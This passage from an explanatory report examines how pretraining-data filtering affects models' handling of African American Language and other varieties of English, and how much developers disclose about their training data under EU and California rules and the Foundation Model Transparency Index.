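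Loosening the filters alone would mostly add lyrics, tweets and keyword lists. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because transcripts of natural speech are scarce online. They recommend involving speakers in choosing text, since collecting more without their consent could expose private conversations. Lucy and colleagues note that some website owners would rather not have their pages in training data.

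## What models learn from the varieties that remain

Filtering toxic text out of training data makes a model worse at predicting African American Language. This is the best-supported link between the choice of training data and how a model handles a variety of English. There is much less evidence that filtering explains why finished models judge its speakers harshly.

Some papers treat the whole chain as settled. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites the finding of Deas and colleagues that filters favor mainstream English, and describes models' poor grasp of the dialect as "a direct result" of the missing data. The argument needs five steps, and researchers have tested them to very different degrees:

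| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Filters remove more text in some varieties than in others | Tested on real datasets, but with an unreliable dialect detector |
| Models trained on the remaining text predict those varieties worse | Tested for a toxicity filter, not for quality classifiers |
| Models that predict a variety worse also understand it worse | Partly tested |
| Scarcity of the variety makes models judge its speakers harshly | Untested |
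| Later training does not undo these effects | Partly tested, with mixed results |

### Matched models trained on filtered text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested the second step. They used Perspective, a classifier trained on online comments rated by people, to remove the more toxic pages from C4, making three versions that kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on each filtered version, all for the same number of training steps.

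The team then measured each model's loss on tweets. The model trained on ordinary C4 already did worse on tweets in African American Language, with a loss of 5.53 per token against 4.77 for White-aligned English. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 1 in 250 and 1 in 120 for the correct token. Filtering raised the loss on both sets of tweets, but raised it more for African American Language. Perspective rates tweets in the dialect as toxic more often than tweets in White-aligned English, so the filter probably removed more of the pages that resemble them.

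The experiment does not separate the effects of grammar and vocabulary. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 34% on the most toxic web pages and by 7% on the least toxic. If the tweets in African American Language contain more swearing, some of their extra loss comes from swear words being filtered out of the training data. A test on pairs of tweets with the same meaning would settle this.

Loss can also hide a large bias, as Welbl and colleagues show for filters that block a model's outputs. If a filter lets through at least a share ε of a model's texts, the loss on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

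−ln(ε) / n per token

A filter that blocks 99 of every 100 texts has an ε of 0.01. On a 100-token text, it adds at most 0.046 to the loss, which is less than 2% of the C4 model's average loss. It could block every text in one dialect and hardly change the loss.

The third step has some support from *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), which examined models adjusted to write less toxic text. Crowdworkers judged that the models roughly kept the topic, fluency and style when continuing prompts in White-aligned English, but that the quality dropped when the prompts were in African American Language.

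Quality filters have had no such test. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters and compared quality and toxicity filters, but they did not score the models on language varieties. Their quality classifier was the one Google used for its PaLM model, which favors text like Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They fine-tuned each model on question answering before testing it. The table gives changes relative to a model trained on C4 without either filter:

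| What the filter removes | Data left | Average over all questions | Questions about books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-quality pages | 91% | +2.5 | −2.2 |
| Lowest-quality pages, strictest setting | 46% | +0.7 | −6.7 |
| Highest-quality pages | 73% | −3.1 | +2.1 |
| Most toxic pages | 98% | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Most toxic pages, strictest setting | 61% | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| Least toxic pages | 92% | +1.7 | +3.8 |

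Quality filtering raised the average score but lowered scores on questions about books, even though the classifier's examples of good text included books. A filter could hurt a language variety in the same way without this showing in the average. The team ran most settings only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. The team also suspects that part of the loss from toxicity filtering comes from having less data.

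### Models trained on one register

A register is the kind of language that suits a situation, such as news, advertising or conversation. Dialect is more common in some registers than in others, so a developer who drops a register may also drop much of a dialect.

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, sorted the English text of HPLT 2.0 by register with an automatic classifier. They chose the version that had gone through deduplication but not the final cleaning, because cleaning rules might remove some registers more than others. They then trained one model with 1.71 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each selection:

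| Training text | Average accuracy on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Equal parts how-to, how-to with information, description and opinion | 47.5% |
| FineWeb | 46.6% |
| All registers in their natural proportions | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion, including reviews and sermons | 44.7% |
| How-to and instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 44.1% |
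| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
| News alone | 41.8% |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

Models trained on different registers learned different skills. The model trained on how-to text did well at physical reasoning and at completing everyday scenes but was among the worst on MMLU. The one trained on narrative did well on questions about social situations.

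Forums, speech and lyrics all score below the natural mix. African American Language tends to appear in these registers, so a developer who chose registers by score would probably remove some of the dialect too. The low scores don't show that such text is useless, since, as Myntti and colleagues point out, none of the benchmarks measures what a model might learn from lyrics. Adding forum text to a five-part mix lowered the average score from 47.2% to 46.4%, but it also reduced the share of every other register, and the team trained only one model per mix.

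### Common and rare forms

Models are likely to handle rare varieties badly because training lowers the average loss over all tokens. If a dialect supplies 0.07% of the tokens, lowering the loss on it by one point lowers the average by only 0.0007. Lowering the loss on all other tokens by 0.0007 would have about the same effect, so a small model gains little by using its limited capacity on the dialect.

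Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, traced a milder imbalance, between American and British English, from training data to model output. They counted 1,813 pairs of American and British forms that differ in spelling or vocabulary in six pretraining datasets. American spellings made up 75% in C4, 77% in RefinedWeb and 73% in Wikipedia. Because Wikipedia's share is close to C4's, most of the imbalance probably comes from who writes online rather than from C4's filters, though the team did not compare filtered with unfiltered text.

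Next, the team gave language models pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form. It kept only pairs with the same number of tokens, so that token count could not explain the result. All ten models, five pretrained models and the same five after later training, had a higher loss on the British sentences. Later training widened the gap for all five.

Finally, the team asked chatbots to answer questions in English, then in British English, and used a program to classify the answers:

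| Model | American answers by default | American answers when asked for British English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 47% |
| Falcon3 7B | 74% | 66% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74% | 70% |

The two smaller models barely switched, although StableLM's developer is British. All four models are now old, and the program that classified the answers was right about 93% of the time on news articles. Still, British English accounts for about a quarter of the training data, while fewer than one C4 page in a thousand is labeled African American Language. The models may have had far less chance to learn that dialect than British spelling.

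Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, studied what predicts how well trained systems handle a dialect. They compared translation across 30 dialects of seven languages. Population size and wealth predicted little. The best predictor was how similar a dialect's vocabulary was to that of the best-served dialect, with a correlation of 0.69 for translation into English. They attribute this to the lack of dialect text in the training data, but they did not measure how much each system had seen. Systems that did better on the standard variety also had wider gaps between it and the other dialects.

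### Better on dialects without dialect text

A model can also improve on a dialect without seeing more of it. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 7B on German, Italian and Arabic text from mC4, most of it in the standard variety. In one version they randomly inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced single letters to imitate unfamiliar spelling in general rather than a particular dialect.

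They then froze the model and trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of standard-language examples. The classifiers had to recognize, for instance, what a user wants. The scores below are for dialects that the classifiers had never seen:

| Further pretraining | German, user's intent | Italian, user's intent | Arabic, topic | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 70.4 | 73.9 | 48.6 |
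| Standard text | 65.4 | 74.1 | 76.8 | 51.4 |
| Standard text with random misspellings | 71.2 | 76.5 | 77.6 | 52.9 |

About two thirds of the gain came from training on ordinary standard text. Llama 2 had trained mostly on English, so any additional German was likely to help with German dialects. A model that is already good at the standard variety might gain less. Training on misspelled text helped most in German, whose dialects in these tests differ from the standard largely in spelling. It helped less than ordinary text with finding names in Arabic, whose dialects also differ in words and grammar.

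The result weakens the third step of the argument. A model can understand a dialect well despite having seen little text in it, at least when the dialect is close to a variety the model knows. The tests did not measure whether the model could write in the dialects.

### Prejudice in finished models

The fourth step concerns prejudice, and nearly all the evidence on it comes from finished models. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and describe the speakers. They gave models tweets such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and versions of them in standard English. Without mentioning race, they asked what the writer was like and compared the probabilities the models gave to each adjective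 in a list.

They tested 12 versions of five models. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 all associated the dialect most strongly with the same five words: dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant and lazy. GPT-4's were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. When the team asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the top words were all positive, including intelligent and brilliant. In hypothetical cases, the models assigned speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs and sentenced them to death more often.

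GPT-4 was trained on human feedback, and OpenAI has not published its data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its behavior comes from the pretraining text and how much from later training. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 had no feedback training, so feedback cannot be the source of their prejudice. T5 was pretrained on C4 and GPT-2 on Reddit-linked pages, yet both ended up with the same five adjectives, which is a reason to doubt that one particular filter is responsible.

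Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the models learned the stereotypes from their training data, but they did not test this. Possible causes include too little ordinary writing in the dialect and too much writing that mocks it. The remedies conflict, because a developer would add text in the first case and remove it in the second. A filter that removed only imitation and mockery could reduce the models' prejudice while making the dialect scarcer in the data.

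A team could test the fourth step directly by training the same model on equal amounts of C4 with and without the word-list filter, since both versions are public, and then giving both models the adjective test. Both versions contain so little African American Language that the difference between them may have no visible effect, so a better design would also include versions with much more of the dialect.

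### What later training adds or removes

Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback often use a reward model, which scores possible answers as people would. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models treat texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. The models matched human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American Language. They frequently gave these texts lower scores, and they steered conversations toward mainstream English even when the user wrote in African American Language. Later training could therefore introduce a bias that did not come from the pretraining data.

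Fine-tuning can also reduce dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, fine-tuned models to treat tweets with the same intent alike, whichever variety they were written in. This reduced the average bias for some traits when the model judged one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently across traits when the model saw both versions together. The bias also grew when the prompt named the dialects.

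Some effects of pretraining survive fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then fine-tuned each one on tasks with dated texts, such as news and tweets. Each year between the pretraining data and the test lowered performance on their measure by an average of 0.41, even when the fine-tuning data came from the same period as the test. A one-year mismatch in the fine-tuning data lowered it by 2.84. Changes in English over a few years are only a rough stand-in for differences between dialects, but the result makes it plausible that the effects of gaps in pretraining text also survive fine-tuning.

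The results of tests on finished models also depend on how the output is judged. Welbl and colleagues prompted their C4 model with tweets in both varieties and scored 25 continuations of each with Perspective. It rated at least one continuation as probably toxic for 72% of the prompts in African American Language and 59% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters, who judged a smaller sample, found almost no difference, with average scores of 0.11 and 0.10. Much of the apparent bias in the model's writing may have come from Perspective.

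### Understanding a variety and writing in it

A system can learn to understand a variety without learning to write it. When Kantharuban and colleagues fine-tuned the translation system OpusMT on Low German, its translations into English improved, but its translations into Low German remained poor. Across the dialects they tested, performance gaps were generally wider for translation into the dialect. A system can handle some variation in its input, but it has no signal that a user wants an answer in anything except the dominant variety.

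Speakers may also want different things from a chatbot. The annotators in the study by Deas and colleagues disagreed about which texts a model should produce. A speaker could reasonably want a chatbot to understand African American Language but reply in mainstream English, particularly if its attempts at the dialect sound like a caricature. That speaker would welcome the steering that Mire and colleagues measured, but it would bother someone who expects a reply in the dialect. Earlier studies that Deas and colleagues cite found that Black users often suspect that developers overlook speakers of the dialect.

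Filtering the pretraining data is a poor way to get a model that understands a kind of text without imitating it, because filtering affects both. When Longpre and colleagues removed toxic pages, their models wrote less toxic text but also became worse at recognizing it. They recommend keeping such text in pretraining and controlling the model's output afterwards. A developer could likewise keep dialect in the pretraining data and ask its speakers, during later training, how they want the model to answer.

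## How much of each recipe is public

What outsiders can learn about a model's training text depends on how much of the recipe its developer publishes. Researchers could work out whose English C4's word list removes because C4 is available with and without the list. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can make that comparison for GPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Four levels of disclosure

| Level | What the developer publishes | What outsiders can do |
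|---|---|---|
| Full release | the data or its exact sources, the code and usually the training logs | rerun the recipe, change one step and train again |
| Data release | the text, without all of the code or logs | search, count and refilter the text, and train on it |
| Described method | steps and thresholds, but no text | build something similar and guess the missing settings |
| General statement | broad kinds of source, such as public web pages | check very little |

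OpenAI has moved down this scale. In 2020 it described GPT-3's filter precisely enough for Gao, and later Gururangan and colleagues, to rebuild the classifier. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI writes that it filtered the text for quality and safety but names no classifier, threshold or reference set.

OpenAI wrote that document because the European Union now requires a summary of each model's training content. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin collects these summaries and grades each one from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. The last column below shows both grades from AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, with transparency first. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.

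| Model or project | Level | What is public about its web text | AIAL grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Full release | the text itself, from 104 Common Crawl snapshots | not listed |
| Marin | Full release, but the data stay with their original hosts | 152 named datasets, many of them from Common Crawl | not listed |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | Full release | data and training code | A, A+ |
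| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | Data release | Nemotron-CC, including the rewritten text | B, C+ |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | General statement | no technical report | not listed |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | General statement | more than 10 trillion tokens of text | C, D+ |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | General statement | roughly 35 trillion tokens in all | not listed |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | Unclear | no EU summary on AIAL's lists | not listed |
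| DeepSeek-V4 | General statement | a low-graded EU summary | D+, D+ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | General statement | Common Crawl and OpenAI's own crawler, but no site names | C+, D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | General statement | Common Crawl and Anthropic's own crawler | C, D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | General statement | broad descriptions of sources | C+, C |

The Olmo team released the exact tokens it trained on, the 9-trillion-token pool they came from, all intermediate checkpoints, the processing code and the training logs. *Olmo 3* also names Marin and Apertus as fully open projects, and lists Qwen 3 among the models whose developers do not disclose their pretraining data. The table's Qwen 3 total is based on the Olmo team's remark that Olmo 3 trained on about a sixth as many tokens.

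A model with downloadable weights may still have undisclosed training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla also praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code, so that model, Apertus, was presumably not among the sixteen.

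System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, can be even vaguer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

### Trying to repeat a recipe

In 2019 Google released the script that builds C4, but not the finished text. Anyone who wanted the data had to obtain the April 2019 snapshot and run the script on it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* describes a rebuild made this way. The script contains every rule and limit, so a rebuild from the same snapshot should be very close to the original.

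A written description leaves more to guess. In 2023 Meta described LLaMA's training data in a paper but did not release the data itself. When Together AI tried to copy the mix for its first RedPajama dataset, it had to guess some of the details. Meta had not said which five Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020 it used, or what threshold it set for its classifier of pages cited in Wikipedia. Meta had reported the size of each source, so outsiders could match the amounts but not check whether they had the same pages. Elazar and colleagues later found that about half of RedPajama's documents were duplicates, and nobody outside Meta can tell whether LLaMA's data had the same problem. RedPajama also included Books3, a collection of pirated books that its host later withdrew over copyright, so the complete mix is no longer available from its official source.

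RefinedWeb's developers described their rules but released only part of the text. Hugging Face originally planned FineWeb as a full open copy, and Li and colleagues wrote their own version of the rules for DCLM. "RefinedWeb" in a later paper's comparison can therefore be either the official sample or a rebuild, which contain different text. The difference can matter, since Hugging Face's copy performed like the original only after the team changed its deduplication method.

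Even a careful paper can contain mistakes that readers can resolve only by checking the code. The FineWeb paper, for example, gives two different limits for duplicated lines. Olmo 3's paper has several inconsistent counts, but anyone can check them against the released files. Olmo 3's released training mix includes the repeated documents, so other teams do not have to redo the sampling.

The remaining obstacle to repeating Olmo 3 is cost. Training and evaluating the first 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which the team prices at $2.75 million. For smaller experiments, the team released a 150-billion-token sample of the pretraining mix, about 2.5% of the total.

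Marin's recipe is public down to the version of each dataset, but repeating it will not give exactly the same text. Held explains that the project downloads datasets from their creators and does not publish copies, so Marin loses any data that a creator withdraws. One source, a code collection called Stack v3, changes regularly because programmers can ask Hugging Face to remove their work. Held accepts that the data are "not exactly reproducible" so that creators stay in control.

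Common Crawl leaves its old files unchanged despite publishers' objections, so developers can rerun an old recipe on the same pages years later. If it deleted articles from old snapshots, the datasets built from those snapshots would be harder to rebuild exactly.

### The few that publish full recipes

Ai2 and a few other developers produced most of the text in Marin's collection, so the supply of open pretraining text depends heavily on their budgets. Reports in June 2026 suggested that Ai2 might stop training Olmo models from scratch. Its existing files would still be useful, but Dolma 3 has no web pages from after late 2024, and Ai2 would have little reason to build a new web dataset if it only adapted other developers' models.

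Other groups continue to publish their data. Marin released the data from its mixing experiments in September 2026, and Liang released Atlantic-CC with its code in December. AIAL has graded 64 summaries, and six received an A or A+ for transparency. All six are from European organizations: Pleias and OpenLLM France with two each, and the Swiss AI Initiative and Aleph Alpha with one each. NVIDIA's B is the best grade among the large American companies.

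### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic comparison of companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each. Twenty of the indicators concern data:

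| Group | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 12 | the five largest public datasets, the name of the web crawler, the sources of licensed and synthetic data |
| Data processing | 3 | the methods, their purpose and how the company carries them out |
| Data properties | 5 | size, languages, subjects, and whether outsiders could recreate the data |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies averaged 41 across all 100 indicators, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. They tended to score poorly on data acquisition and data properties, as they had in earlier years. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. AI21 Labs scored 66, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14.

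The drop from 58 to 41 overstates the change in behavior, because the team replaced many indicators and raised the standard for others. But only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74% a year earlier.

No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders cannot judge how much benchmark contamination contributed to a model's scores. Held's team reported its search for benchmark text and the number of tokens it removed, but the Index did not score Marin. It also left out Ai2, Hugging Face and NVIDIA, so its average does not cover the developers that publish the most data.

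### The European Union's summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to provide summaries for older ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source models are not exempt.

The Commission published a template for the purpose in July 2025. In European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), it calls the required information a "common minimal baseline". The template has three parts:

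1. General information covers the model's name and release date, the languages in the data, and the amount of text, images, audio and video.
2. Data sources cover public datasets, licensed datasets, other private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else.
3. Data processing covers how the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content, with an optional field for other information.

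The size of the text data can be reported only as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. C4 and Dolma 3's training mix fall in the same range, although the Dolma 3 mix is 38 times larger. A model trained on 11 trillion tokens would likewise be in the same range as one trained on 100 trillion.

Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data they use for one kind of content, according to Spain's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2025). If a developer's public datasets contained 5 trillion tokens of text, the threshold would be 150 billion tokens, so the developer would have to name C4, with 156 billion, but not Wikipedia, with a few billion.

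The data-processing part has no required field for quality classifiers, language thresholds or deduplication. OpenAI entered only "N/A" in the optional field for GPT-6 Astra. A developer can therefore fill in every mandatory field and reveal almost none of its filtering recipe. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes how academics campaigned for data disclosures as a kind of nutrition label. The comparison suits the template, since a food label lists ingredients but not how the manufacturer processed them.

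### What companies have published so far

For most of the first year, the largest companies did not publish summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) criticized the release of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models in Europe without meaningful summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the paper behind AIAL's grades, found only four summaries in January 2026, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI.

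*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) suggests that companies were taking advantage of the period before the Commission could punish anyone. The timing of later summaries fits this explanation. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro, is dated 2 July 2026, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

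Since then it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

AIAL has now found 80 summaries, but it also lists 46 models that appear to need one and have none. Four of the 46 are versions of IBM's Granite, although IBM came first in Stanford's Index. A company that is open with researchers may still not publish the required summary, or may publish it where AIAL could not find it.

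The summaries from the leading companies also give little detail. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* criticizes Anthropic for describing no dataset except Common Crawl and for saying too little about crawled pages. AIAL's *Gemma 4* finds that Google's summary for Gemma 4 hardly differs from its summary for Gemini 3 Pro, and that both are general where the template requires detail. When enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Companies have a strong reason to reveal as little as possible, because a detailed list could become evidence against them in such lawsuits.

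### California's law and a stricter proposal

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems offered to the public since January 2022, according to an alert from the law firm Goodwin, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets in twelve categories, including the sources or owners of the data. Other categories include copyrighted material, private data and how the developer cleaned or filtered the data (Orr, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, 2026).

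California therefore requires information about filtering, which is optional in the EU template, but companies have so far disclosed little about it. According to Orr, OpenAI's statement lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labeled data and user data. PYMNTS judged in January that early filings by OpenAI and Anthropic fell well short of detailing individual datasets. The law asks for a high-level summary, and a broad description can pass as one.

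Courts may also overturn all or part of the law. xAI argued in court that the law violates the US Constitution by forcing companies to reveal trade secrets and by compelling speech. A federal court in California rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI has appealed.

Orr doubts that longer lists would be enough, because they show what is in a dataset but not why the developer chose it. For example, a list would leave out the failed attempt to deduplicate across the whole archive that Penedo and colleagues describe in the FineWeb paper. Without that account, other teams might have repeated the mistake or assumed that FineWeb's remaining duplicates were an oversight.

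A proposed California law, AB 412, would go further and require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called compliance practically impossible in an article that Techdirt reprinted in June 2026, when state lawmakers were considering the bill for a second year. Mullin gives several reasons:

- The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works.
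- Owners can register some works, such as private software code, without showing them to the public.
- A post on a forum rarely comes with any information about who owns it or whether the author registered it.
- The bill covers anyone who offers a generative model to Californians, including volunteers and small nonprofits. Universities and government bodies are exempt.

This objection is strong against a complete list of copyrighted works, particularly for a dataset with billions of documents, but much weaker against a list of web addresses. Developers of open datasets already publish the address of each page, which is how researchers could count C4's tokens by website. Owners could search such a list for their own sites, and the developer would not need to know who holds any copyright. Companies' objections to publishing the list would be about trade secrets and lawsuits, not feasibility.

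### What open datasets can reveal about closed models

In their EU summaries, OpenAI names Common Crawl as the one large public dataset in GPT-6 Astra's training data, and Anthropic names it for Claude Opus 5. These companies evidently added their own crawlers without giving up the public archive, which qualifies Hall's view that the largest companies have moved to their own. The summaries do not give the archive's share. If OpenAI applied the 3% threshold, Common Crawl supplied more than 3% of the text from public datasets, but the share could be 5% or 95%.

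The companies' own crawlers could collect a very different selection of pages. Orr notes that outsiders do not know how these crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. In Ostendorff's simulations, the order in which a crawler visited pages strongly affected how many high-scoring pages it found.

OpenAI gives the types of the most relevant sites that its crawler GPTBot visited but doesn't name the sites. The types include academic and patent repositories, legal and government sites, document-sharing services and community sites. Patents were also prominent in C4. Document-sharing services probably hold many PDFs, which Common Crawl mostly lacks.

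OpenAI's summary gives the period of crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. Either it obtained older crawls from someone else, in which case some of the "crawled" text could overlap with Common Crawl, or the dates refer to when the pages first appeared.

Google's position is different because it already crawls the web for its search engine. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, publishers can use a separate setting, Google-Extended, to stop Google from training future Gemini models on the pages it crawls. Google can presumably train on pages from sites that have not used this setting, and its search crawler reaches far more of the web than Common Crawl does in a month.

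Closed datasets differ from the open ones in several other ways:

- **Opt-outs:** OpenAI tries to apply sites' instructions for GPTBot to public datasets as well. If it does so consistently, its Common Crawl text lacks pages that remain in FineWeb or Dolma 3, and news sites probably account for many of them.
- **Private material:** OpenAI has partnerships that can include archives closed to the public. These may return some of the news that the opt-outs remove.
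- **Generated text:** OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among other models, to write training data for GPT-6 Astra, partly for languages and subjects with little specialized text. It does not give the amount.
- **Conversations:** OpenAI may train on what people write in ChatGPT and Codex, unless they opt out. No open dataset has anything on that scale.

OpenAI writes that its crawler, GPTBot, is not designed to circumvent paywalls, and Anthropic makes a similar promise about ClaudeBot in its *Training Data Summary* (2026). Skrenta said much the same about CCBot, which nevertheless stored many paywalled articles. Whether GPTBot and ClaudeBot also do so depends on how they load a page, which neither company's statement covers.

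Because of these differences, open datasets are a better guide to how a filter works than to what a closed dataset contains. A fastText classifier trained on chatbot answers will favor text that resembles them, and MinHash will miss the same kinds of near-copies, no matter who uses the tools. If OpenAI uses such tools, the tests on open data apply to them. But OpenAI mentions only "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering", which could describe almost any recipe since C4.

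Measurements of one dataset's composition don't necessarily apply to another, even when both come from Common Crawl. For example, the share of documents labeled African American Language is about 200 times higher in RedPajama-v2 than in FineWeb-Edu. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published nothing that shows which of the two each company's training text resembles more.
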